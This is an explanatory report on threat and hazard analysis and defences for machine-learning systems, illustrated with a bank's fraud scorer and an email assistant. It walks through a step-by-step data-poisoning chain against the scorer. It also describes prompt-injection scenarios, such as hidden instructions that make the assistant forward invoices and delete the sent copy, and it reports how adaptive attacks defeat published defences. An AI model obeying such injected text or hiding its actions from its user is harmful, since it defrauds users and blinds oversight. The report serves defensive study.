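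*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a forerunner with nearly the same research questions, reported 89 scenarios, although its counts by source add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the literature. The later study's total is almost the same, but it includes only 12 database incidents and 55 scenarios from papers. Real incidents can't have disappeared, so the selection must have changed. The bank can't use either total to judge how common any attack is. The later study also wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images, so readers should check individual entries.

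### From losses to unsafe actions

Even a perfect catalogue of attacks would leave out harm that nobody intends. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method associated above all with Nancy Leveson of MIT. Its central idea is that losses come from inadequate control. A system can do damage even when every part works as designed, because a human or machine decision-maker acts on wrong or missing information.

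*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains the method and tries it on an advanced AI system. The method has four stages. Analysts identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out the scenarios that would make those actions unsafe.

A loss is any harm, damage or cost that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the bank, one loss might be that fraudsters take money from the bank or its customers, and another that genuine customers can't pay. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One of the bank's hazards is that the scorer in use gives low scores to a pattern of payments that fraudsters can exploit. The outside condition is that fraudsters find the pattern. A constraint is the hazard reversed, so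 here the bank must not use a scorer that gives low scores to such a pattern.

The hazard doesn't require an attacker. A fraud ring could cause it by poisoning the training data, but so could a software update that loses all fraud reports from one region for a month. In both cases, the scorer would learn to treat that region's frauds as harmless. A threat analysis would find the ring but would probably miss the update.

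The next drawing shows who controls what. Mylius counts people, teams, programs and language model agents as controllers. Each one gives commands to some process and gets feedback from it.

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-or-hold rule | Approves or holds a payment | Card payments | None |
| Nightly job | Promotes a newly trained scorer into use | The scorer | A test on the last seven days' payments |
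| Data team | Pauses retraining or restores an older scorer | The nightly job | The job's test results; monthly fraud losses |
| Staff who take fraud reports | Mark payments as fraud | The training labels | Customers' calls |
| Vendor | Releases a new merchant model | The merchant model | Complaints from client banks |

Here the nightly job is a decision-maker that replaces the bank's main defence every 24 hours without anyone's approval. The data-flow drawing would show it as just another box that data pass through.

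For each control action, the analysts then consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the promotion of a new scorer, they give:

| The action is | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Missing | Fraudsters change their methods, but the job leaves the old scorer in use |
| Present and harmful | The job promotes a scorer that has learned from poisoned records |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The job promotes a scorer before customers have reported the frauds in its training data |
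| Too long or too short | Not applicable, since promotion happens in an instant |

The last way does apply to the data team. If the team pauses retraining because of suspicious records and doesn't resume until months after removing them, the bank will be using an outdated scorer. At this stage the analysts only record which hazards each unsafe action could lead to. They don't consider how likely any of this is or whether a safeguard already exists.

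### A chain worked to the end

The fourth stage looks for the causes. Take the two entries in which the job promotes a poisoned scorer and promotes it too early. The bank's nightly job trains on payments that are more than seven days old, and treats every payment without a fraud report as harmless. It tests the new scorer on the last seven days and promotes it if it makes no more errors than the old one. Customers take 14 days on average to report a fraud, because many of them only notice it on a statement. The fraud ring's poisoning attack, sketched earlier, could then go like this:

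1. For a month, the ring makes its small, unreported payments to its own shop.
2. The nightly job learns that the pattern is harmless.
3. The job tests the new scorer. The last seven days contain more of the ring's payments, also unreported, so the test counts a low score for the pattern as correct.
4. The job promotes the scorer.
5. The ring starts using stolen cards in the same pattern, 100 payments a day at $400 each.
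6. The victims' reports arrive, on average 14 days after each payment.

In those 14 days the ring takes 14 × 100 × $400 = $560,000. The job also promotes 14 more scorers. From the second week, these are also trained on the ring's stolen-card payments, most of which are still labeled "harmless". The data team can't fix this by restoring the previous night's scorer, because it has the same blind spot.

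How bad is the test in step 3? If reporting delays follow a simple exponential curve, the share of frauds still unreported after t days is

e^(−t/14)

Averaged over the last seven days, that is (14/7) × (1 − e^(−7/14)), or 79 per cent. Most of the frauds in the test data therefore look harmless, and the test counts an error when a scorer correctly catches one of them. As a result, the test slightly favours a poisoned scorer over a good one.

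Every component in this chain works as the programmers intended. The training fits the labels, and the test compares scores with labels. The fault is in the timing, because the job makes a decision every day but the information that could show the decision to be wrong takes two weeks to arrive.

If the job trained and tested only on payments at least 45 days old, at most 4 per cent of the frauds would still lack a report, but the scorer would get its first examples of every new kind of fraud six weeks late. Waiting also wouldn't help with the ring's own payments, which nobody will ever report because they have no victims. The bank needs a check that doesn't depend on fraud reports. Before promoting the new scorer, it could compare that scorer with one from several weeks ago on the same payments, and have a person look at any group whose scores have dropped sharply. After promotion, it could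 watch for a sudden rise in approvals at a few small shops. Both checks are detectors, and the analysis shows that they belong in the gap between a control action and its feedback.

### Why a list of attacks would miss this

ATLAS does include the attack. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of details from the catalogue's data file, lists "Poison Training Data" as a technique. A bank that found this entry would probably filter its training records. It would not learn from the entry that its final test relies on the same late reports as its training, because that dependence is specific to the bank.

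McGraw and colleagues come closer. Their list of risks includes feedback loops and the time at which data arrive, since an attacker can easily control network delays. A careful analyst who had both entries might well find the whole chain without STPA. STPA adds a routine in which analysts must ask, for every control action, what feedback the controller gets and when, so they depend less on having a good idea at the right moment.

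Writing down the delay also shows that flooding the bank with false fraud reports, an item on the STRIDE list, could do more than burden the call centre. If it doubled the average delay to 28 days, it would double the ring's takings to $1,120,000.

The feedback column of the control table shows more gaps. The approve-or-hold rule gets no feedback on the payments it holds. A held payment never goes through, so the bank can't find out whether it was genuine unless the customer complains, and the scorer's mistakes on held payments stay out of its training data. Feedback on the merchant model goes to the vendor as complaints, and the bank gets no sign that a new version behaves differently. It could get one by running a fixed set of merchant names through each version and comparing the results.

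The mail assistant has a worse version of the problem. Its user can check what it has sent in the sent folder, but an injected instruction could tell it to forward an invoice and then delete the sent copy. In STPA's terms, a controller can erase the feedback its supervisor relies on. Keeping a record that the assistant can't change would fix this.

STPA assumes the worst outside conditions and, unlike an attack tree, assigns no costs or probabilities, so the bank can't use it to decide whether to work on the promotion test or the vendor first. Mylius says that threat modelling can supply the list of hazards for STPA. The bank can also add the six-step chain from STPA to its attack tree and estimate the costs, which would show that poisoning costs $8,000 and can earn $560,000.

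### How far to trust the result

Two groups of analysts won't necessarily find the same threats and hazards. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, two security professionals double-checked the labels that assigned each weakness to a life-cycle phase and a system layer. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the study had already found those weaknesses, so this agreement isn't evidence that two teams starting from scratch would draw the same tree. The shift in sources between the 2022 and 2025 counts suggests that they might not.

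There is little evidence that threat and hazard analysis reduces attacks. McGraw and colleagues write only that applying their list to a specific system "should yield fruit". Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, a modest claim based on one demonstration, and recommends it as a complement to existing checks. The best practical result that Mylius cites is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging for such a small effort, but the pilot concerned the reliability of a service, with no attacker trying to get round the repairs, and the figure is a judgement made with hindsight. A convincing test would have several teams analyse the same system with different methods, then compare what they found with the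 attacks that followed.

The results also go out of date. According to MITRE, ATLAS held 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025. By May 2026 it held about 170, so a bank that had gone through the whole catalogue eight months earlier would have seen about two-thirds of the new total. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS is now updated monthly and has expanded its coverage of language models and agents. The mail assistant's maker therefore has more reason to keep up than the bank does.

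Nightly retraining makes this worse, though less than one might expect. In the five months that Google's pilot took, the bank would have replaced its scorer about 150 times. Measurements of a particular scorer, such as how many test purchases it takes to evade it, would describe a model no longer in use. The control structure would still be correct, because the same job, test and late reports applied to all 150 scorers. That structure changes when the bank adds a data source, changes vendors or lets a program take over a decision from a person, so the analysts should repeat the analysis then.

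Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of the work, since the method breaks it into regular steps. That would make the analysis easier to repeat. Language models would be better suited to answering the four questions about each control action than to drawing the control structure, where the analyst has to know, for example, that customers take two weeks to notice a fraud.

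## Which attacks can be prevented, and where does prevention stop?

In its analysis, the bank identified attacks it needs to stop, including evasive purchases, poisoned records and a tampered merchant model. The mail assistant's maker mainly needs to stop prompt injection. Each kind of preventive defence depends on an assumption about what the attacker can do. The bank's figures are again illustrative.

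### Training on manipulated inputs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against evasion. During training, a program alters each example in whatever way most increases the model's error, within a fixed limit, and the model learns from the altered example with its correct label. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max of J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε ]

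where J is the model's error and ε the limit on the change, as before. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The program approximates the inner maximum with several small steps along the gradient.

Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, while stronger attacks defeated many others. They add that training against stronger attacks produces a more resilient model. Adversarial training still offers no guarantee, because an attacker may find a more damaging alteration than those used in training.

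Adversarial training also usually makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs, and according to Vassilev and colleagues it may make their results less fair. If the bank's retrained scorer wrongly held an extra 0.5 per cent of payments, about 5,000 more customers a day would have a genuine purchase held, so retraining would be worthwhile only if attacks were common enough. With ten attack steps per example, training computes about eleven gradients instead of one, so a two-hour nightly run would take about 22 hours.

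### Proofs about single inputs

Certified robustness replaces practice with proof, which covers every permitted change to a given input, whatever method the attacker uses.

Randomized smoothing does this for large models. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

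R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, and "shorter" refers to ordinary straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.42 for a vote of 80 to 20 per cent and 1.16 for a vote of 99 to 1 per cent. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the proof holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly within this radius can move each number by at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. More noise widens the radius but makes the image harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

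Formal verification reaches certainty by analysing the network itself. One method translates a small network into logical constraints and has a solver search for a permitted change to the input that alters the answer. Another calculates the outputs for all permitted inputs together, using a slightly larger region that is easier to compute, and checks that every output in that region gives the same answer. Vassilev and colleagues consider these methods promising but limited by the computation they require, the size of network they can handle and the operations they support.

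Neither kind of proof suits the bank well. Smoothing adds noise to the inputs, which makes sense for an amount but not for a merchant category. Smoothing with 1,000 copies of each payment would also mean computing a billion scores a day instead of a million. A thief who cuts a purchase from $900 to $90 has probably left the certified range.

### Limiting what a few records can do

For poisoning, the equivalent of a limited change to an input is a limited number of bad records. Differential privacy, which bounds how much any one record can affect the result of training, therefore also bounds poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues credit the idea to Ma and colleagues. If an attacker controls k records, applying the definition k times gives

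Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

where d includes the attacker's records and d′ doesn't. Let S be all the scorers that give the fraud ring's pattern a low score. Suppose ε is 0.1, and clean data would produce such a scorer 1 per cent of the time. With 10 poisoned records the chance is at most 2.7 per cent, and with 40 it is at most 55 per cent. From 47 records on, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and tells the bank nothing.

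A ring that makes one payment a day from each of 40 accounts creates 1,200 records in a month. The bank could treat all payments from one account as a single record, which would bring k back to 40, but training would then need more noise to hide each account's larger contribution.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that the noise lowers accuracy. A new kind of fraud also starts with a handful of records, so a training method that keeps a fraud scorer from learning much from 10 poisoned records also keeps it from learning much from 10 genuine fraud reports.

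Alternatively, the bank could divide its accounts into 100 groups, train one scorer on each group and hold a payment if most scorers vote to hold it. A poisoned account can corrupt only the scorer trained on its group. If 70 scorers would vote to hold a payment, an attacker has to corrupt at least 20 of them to remove the majority. But 40 accounts placed at random would land in about 33 groups, so this ring might succeed. Each scorer also has only a hundredth of the data to learn from. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for poisoning aimed at one subpopulation, such as a single shop's customers.

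### Restricting access and privileges

Someone with no way into a system can't attack it. If only two employees can change the bank's training code, a fraudster has to break into their accounts, bribe one of them or find a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. The restriction prevents tampering only if none of these succeeds. The bank also can't shut out people whose data it needs. Cardholders and merchants have to be able to create payment records, and even a digital signature on a fraud report proves only who sent it, not that the report is true.

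Least privilege extends the idea to people and programs that do have access, by giving each only the powers its job needs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such rules for agents, such as letting an agent use only the tools and data its current task requires, or transfer money only to a verified contact. If the mail assistant's user asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant needs only the tool that reads mail, not the tools that send mail, delete it or make payments. If instructions in an email then lead the model to attempt a payment, the payment fails because ordinary software blocks the call.

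Progent, a published system of this kind, checks every tool call against a list of written rules. Its weak point is that a language model writes those rules and updates them as the task proceeds. Xiang and colleagues point out that the updating model reads unrestricted material from outside. An attacker can therefore try to get that model to widen the permissions.

### Separating the plan from the mail

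An assistant can misuse even the permissions it needs for its job. If it may send mail in order to answer Maria, it can also send mail to a thief. Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from and where it may go. The program gives every value two labels, one for integrity (who could have written or altered it) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). A value computed from several others takes the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality among them. The program blocks any consequential action that depends on low-integrity data, and any message that would send confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

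CaMeL, designed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds an agent around this principle. Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send Maria the meeting time from Tom's last email.

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: fetch Tom's last email, extract the meeting time, look up Maria's address in the contacts, send her the time.
2. An ordinary interpreter, which contains no language model, runs the program one step at a time.
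3. For the extraction, the interpreter passes Tom's email to a second language model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter labels that answer as coming from Tom's email, and records who may read it.
5. Before sending, it checks the recipient and the labels against fixed rules.

Suppose an attacker has taken over Tom's account, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that touches invoices. The worst it can do is return a false meeting time, or the attacker's own words if the interpreter accepts any text in that field. The design guarantees which actions the assistant can take, but not that what Maria reads is true. This guarantee holds even though the models behave probabilistically, because neither model controls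 what the interpreter allows.

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they can be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text gets the user's trusted label. In the deployed form of FIDES, another system built on such labels, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

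Data can also leak when every label is correct. If the user asks the assistant to alert a colleague whenever Tom reports a delay, whoever controls Tom's email decides whether the alert goes out, and anyone who sees the alert learns something about the email. The CaMeL paper demonstrates such leaks, known as side channels, in CaMeL itself.

### The price in completed tasks

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office-style tasks for agents. They reported that it completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no attack within their threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues add that the defended agent took in about 2.8 times as much text and produced about 2.7 times as much, which raises its running cost by a similar factor.

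In later tests, defences reduced task completion much more. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with 13 earlier ones on four benchmarks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo | ASB | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
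| None | 62.5 / 86.0 | 46.8 / 77.8 | 53.7 / 68.3 | 38.7 / 80.7 |
| Tool filter (removes tools) | 3.4 / 34.5 | 9.5 / 56.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 29.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 44.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 28.4 / 68.7 |
| Progent | 7.1 / 80.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 77.1 |
| RATION | 0.0 / 83.6 | 0.0 / 80.0 | 1.4 / 63.3 | 16.5 / 80.4 |

AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to plan based on what it finds as it works. CaMeL stopped almost every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its security result there means little. On AgentDojo, it completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent, a far bigger loss than its designers reported. The two tests used different language models, and the loss of completed tasks evidently varies a great deal with the model that writes the plan.

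RATION takes limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and adds limits on tools and activity based on past runs of similar tasks. The limits from the request provided most of the protection. On AgentDyn, they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent, while ordinary task completion fell from 68.3 to 65.0 per cent. This is encouraging for the mail assistant because its users often name a recipient or an amount.

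The top score deserves some caution because Du and colleagues were testing their own product idea and drew its other limits from past runs on the same benchmarks. When they optimised attacks against RATION in one part of DTap, the attack success rate rose from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent. Most of the successful attacks had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and RATION was designed on the assumption that nobody could change them. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2 per cent.

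### Why the guarantees run out

Any limit on the attacker is a modelling assumption. A certificate for changes up to size ε doesn't cover larger changes, which an attacker may still make. The defender can't just keep raising ε, because a large enough change turns a fraudulent payment into a genuine one, so the correct label changes too. Vassilev and colleagues add that, given existing theoretical results, fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions.

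Rules about actions are limited in a different way, because software can check a recipient or an amount exactly but can't check meaning. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of all urgent emails. No fixed rule defines "urgent", and a stranger can make any message sound urgent. In another example, a coding agent reads advice to install a software package that looks relevant but is malicious. People who follow instructions they find online fall for the same advice. Banning the agent from installing packages would prevent this attack, but the agent then couldn't do much programming.

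The user may also reasonably want the agent to act on what it reads, for example by asking it to "do what the landlord's email asks". A plan written before anyone opens the email can't contain the right steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks context-dependent. It surveyed 78 papers and found that defences and benchmarks had largely left these tasks out. It also tested eight defences on a new benchmark made of such tasks, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some of the defences that control an agent's actions used up to three times the normal computation, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

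This helps explain why CaMeL does better on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn. Xiang and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through. They argue that agents in normal use often need to do this, because even a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can break a fixed plan. But if an agent can revise its plan in response to outside material, an attacker can try to influence the revision.

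### What NIST, the NCSC and OpenAI have said

Official advice now assumes that some of these attacks will succeed. In NIST's taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues write that current measures don't fully protect against every prompt injection technique. They suggest that developers assume an attack is possible whenever a system reads untrusted material, and design for it, for example by using several language models with different permissions. They also say that making predictive models resist evasion while staying accurate is an open problem.

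The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in a post that Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers stop SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before inserting the data, so the database never runs the data as a command. Prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in this way because a language model doesn't separate data from instructions, according to the summary in ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar, since a database language has strict rules for where a command ends and ordinary language doesn't.

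NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls such systems "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the system can do with fixed safeguards that contain no language model. It warns that, in the worst case, an attacker could do as much harm as if they had direct access to the system's tools. With the mail assistant, the attacker could read and delete the user's mail and make payments.

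OpenAI reached a similar view about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025). Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams aimed at people. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company hopes to keep making attacks harder by combining automated searches for new ones with adversarial training and safeguards around the model.

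The three statements concern systems that read untrusted text and can act on it. They don't imply that every attack on every system is unavoidable. For example, an assistant with no payment tool can't pay a thief.

### Attackers who know the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The defences included special wording in the prompt, models trained to resist injection, and filters that try to recognise malicious text. The original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. According to a summary by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, and human testers reached 100 per cent. The results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be nearly worthless as evidence that a defence will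 stop attackers who adapt to it. They do not favour detection over prevention, because some of the defences that were tested are detectors.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection tests against coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38 and 99 per cent. The real rate rises more slowly, probably because some of the situations tested were much harder to attack than others.

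CaMeL, FIDES and Progent weren't among the 12. Their checks are ordinary software. Clever wording can't fool the check itself, so an attacker has to find something harmful that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack they wrote by hand to get round it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They call this one small data point. The model was weak, the adaptive attack used a single template, and they didn't try stronger automated attacks.

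### When controls outside the model made no difference

A larger test in October 2026 gave a less favourable result. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents do 40 software tasks by typing commands on an isolated computer, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in files, program output and other material the agents would read. Across 19 undefended models, an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded.

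Nguyen and colleagues then adapted Progent and the core idea of CaMeL to this setting. They ran five models on the same 200 combinations of task and attack, with each control and with neither. Neither control detectably reduced the attack success rate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped with those of the undefended baseline in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent under Progent. The 6.5 per cent may be too low, because a spending cap had cut this model's runs short in the main benchmark. Progent also reduced the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which they recorded it.

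Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models with extra training to ignore injected instructions, did better. On a separate set of 400 combinations, it cut successful attacks from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for the smaller model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for the larger one, each compared with the ordinary Llama model it came from. No test compared the controls with Meta-SecAlign on the same models and cases.

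Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion about the outside controls to their own adaptations, which had to judge free-form commands. This limit is important because the mail assistant has separate tools for reading, sending and paying, so a rule can forbid one while allowing another, whereas an agent in INFUSE has a single tool that runs almost any command. Many of the INFUSE attacks also look like normal work, such as changing a version number in a project file. The 200 combinations came from 20 attacks, none of which involved data theft, the harm that information-flow control is best placed to stop. The scoring was also noisy, which makes modest improvements harder to see. In a check weighted towards difficult cases, the language model that judged the runs missed 24 of 60 compromises that people had identified.

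INFUSE includes evidence that the software around a model affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding agents with more structured tools, and only 102 succeeded again. Some drop is likely when researchers rerun only attacks that succeeded the first time, but probably not one as large as 78 per cent.

The good result for Meta-SecAlign is also limited, because INFUSE used attacks that were fixed in advance. When Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated Meta-SecAlign, adaptive attackers succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The most effective defence in INFUSE's main comparison told the model to follow only the user's request and repeated the reminder after every step. On a subset of especially vulnerable tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, but it may also do less well against adaptive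 attackers.

### Using both levels

Xiang and colleagues argued for combining the two approaches in March 2026. They accept that some security decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules, and that a language model acting as judge can itself be manipulated by an injection. They propose restricting what the judge sees and decides. When an agent proposes a change to its plan, the judge would receive the change in a fixed format, without the web page or email that prompted it, and would decide only whether the change is acceptable. The model then has to resist manipulation in one narrow task, which is easier to train and test than resisting manipulation by any text.

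For the landlord's email, the assistant might propose "pay $1,200 to a new account, described as rent". The judge would receive the amount, the new account and the user's request, but none of the landlord's wording. It could detect that the account is new and pass the decision to the user, as Xiang and colleagues recommend for ambiguous cases. It couldn't determine whether the landlord had changed banks, and the user might have to phone the landlord to find out.

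## How do preventive defences and detectors differ in scope?

Adversarial training, permission rules and a plan written before the assistant opens any mail are all meant to make an attack fail. A detector only has to identify the attack, and something else has to act on the alarm. This difference affects which parts of a pipeline a defence can cover, what the defender must know in advance, who bears the consequences of mistakes and how a failure is discovered. The figures for the bank and the mail assistant are again illustrative.

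### A right answer or an alarm

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review of defences, separates robust classification from anomaly detection. A robust classifier gives the correct answer even when the input has been manipulated. An anomaly detector flags inputs that look unlike normal ones, and the system can then refuse to answer.

Miller and colleagues begin their case for detection by considering who sent the input. If a clinic sends a scan for diagnosis and an attacker alters it on the way, a correct diagnosis still helps the clinic, provided the attacker doesn't also alter the answer. If the attacker created the input, no honest person is waiting for the answer. Even the clinic would benefit more from knowing about the attack, because it could scan the patient again. This analysis excludes physical attacks, such as defacing a road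 sign.

The argument fits a service that labels images for whoever sends them. It fits the bank less well, because the bank itself uses the answer. If a thief alters a payment and a robust scorer still gives it a high score, the bank holds the payment and loses nothing. But the score doesn't show that anyone tampered with the payment, so the thief can keep trying other changes. An alarm would give the bank a reason to block the card.

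### One model or the whole chain

Robust training protects one model against changes to its inputs, but it doesn't protect the bank's approve-or-hold rule or the staff who take fraud reports. Preventive measures outside the model can protect more of the pipeline, though each blocks only one route of attack. For example, encrypting payment data between the shop and the bank stops anyone from altering it on the way, whatever models the bank uses.

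A detector that monitors results can cover several attack routes at once. A sudden rise in approvals at a small shop could come from poisoned records, a tampered merchant model or the exception in the approve-or-hold rule. The bank would see the rise in each case, but would then have to find the cause.

Detectors can also examine several inputs together, which matters most for model extraction, where an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries. No single query does any harm, and a robust model gives the attacker better training data because it answers every query correctly. Miller and colleagues criticise a preventive defence that randomly varied a classifier's parameters because the classifier stayed accurate, so attackers still got mostly correct answers. On some datasets, the defence reduced the success rate of the evasion attacks that followed from 80 to 65 per cent.

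If the attacker sends random values as queries, each one looks unlike any real record, and a series of them is even less likely to come from honest users. Miller and colleagues argue that spreading such queries over many automated accounts wouldn't hide them. A gang that makes plausible test purchases is harder to spot, because the bank might have to compare cards and notice that 40 new ones made small payments at the same shop within an hour. Detection that looks at a sequence of queries or actions is called stateful detection. Preventive rules can also count actions, but a daily limit on payments per card restricts honest and dishonest customers alike.

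### Known signatures and unusual behaviour

Every defence depends on something specified in advance. Robust training needs a description of the changes an attacker may make, and an access rule needs a list of who may do what. A detector needs a description of either known attacks or normal behaviour.

Signature detection compares each event with a stored list of known attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, give an example from spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside attached images, where text filters couldn't read them. Defenders responded by storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) of each known spam image and using text recognition software to extract the words. Spammers then added random noise to the images. With an ordinary hash, even a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so the altered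 image no longer matches the list.

When a signature matches, an analyst knows at once which attack has arrived. But signatures only cover attacks that someone has seen before, and attackers can corrupt the list of signatures. Biggio and Roli mention a 2006 attack that misled software that automatically generates malware signatures.

Anomaly detection starts from normal behaviour. Dorothy Denning (1987) set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which assumes that exploiting a computer system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, for example, may do so at a different hour or from a different place than the account's owner. One of Denning's tests keeps the mean and standard deviation of some measure of activity and flags a new value x if

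|x − mean| > d · standard deviation

where the defender chooses d. Whatever the distribution of the values, at most 1/d² of them can fall this far from the mean.

Suppose a bank customer's payments average $60 with a standard deviation of $25. With d = 4, the bank flags any payment above $160. If it sets every customer's threshold this way, the formula guarantees only that it will flag no more than 1/16 of ordinary payments, or 62,500 of its million daily payments. If amounts followed a normal curve, it would flag about 60. Real spending is more uneven than that, so the true number probably lies between the two, and all of the flagged payments could be genuine.

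In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators seldom used machine-learning anomaly detectors, although researchers had published many. Part of their answer was that network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common. An operator who learns only that something is unusual still has to work out whether it is an attack. A bank's anomaly detector could similarly flag an honest customer who buys a wedding dress abroad at midnight, yet miss the fraud ring's small payments to its own shop because each one looks ordinary.

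Normal behaviour can also be a pattern of activity inside a model. A detector that Miller and colleagues favour compares a neural network's internal activity on an input with its usual activity for each class. If someone has slightly altered a photograph of a cat so that the network answers "dog", the activity may be unusual for a dog and too typical of a cat. The method assumes that the change is small, but assumes nothing about how the attacker found it.

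In practice, many detectors fall between these two approaches. Designers train some on labelled examples of attacks, hoping they will recognise similar ones, but Miller and colleagues report that one such detector generalised poorly to attacks outside its training data. They also note that designers often use examples of an attack to set an anomaly detector's thresholds. The detector has then been tuned to that attack, so a good test result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

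### What counts as unusual

Adversarial training defends against input changes up to a fixed size. An anomaly detector may do better as the change grows, because a heavily altered input tends to look less like real data. In a test by Miller and colleagues, the share of altered images that both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector peaked at an intermediate size of change. This suggests that the two kinds of defence could cover different sizes of change within the same attack.

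The bank can't rely on this pattern. A thief who cuts a purchase from $900 to $90 makes a large change, but the result is more ordinary than the original. Biggio and Roli point out more generally that rejecting inputs far from the training data doesn't help once an attacker's input has the same features as honest ones. Tightening the limits catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs.

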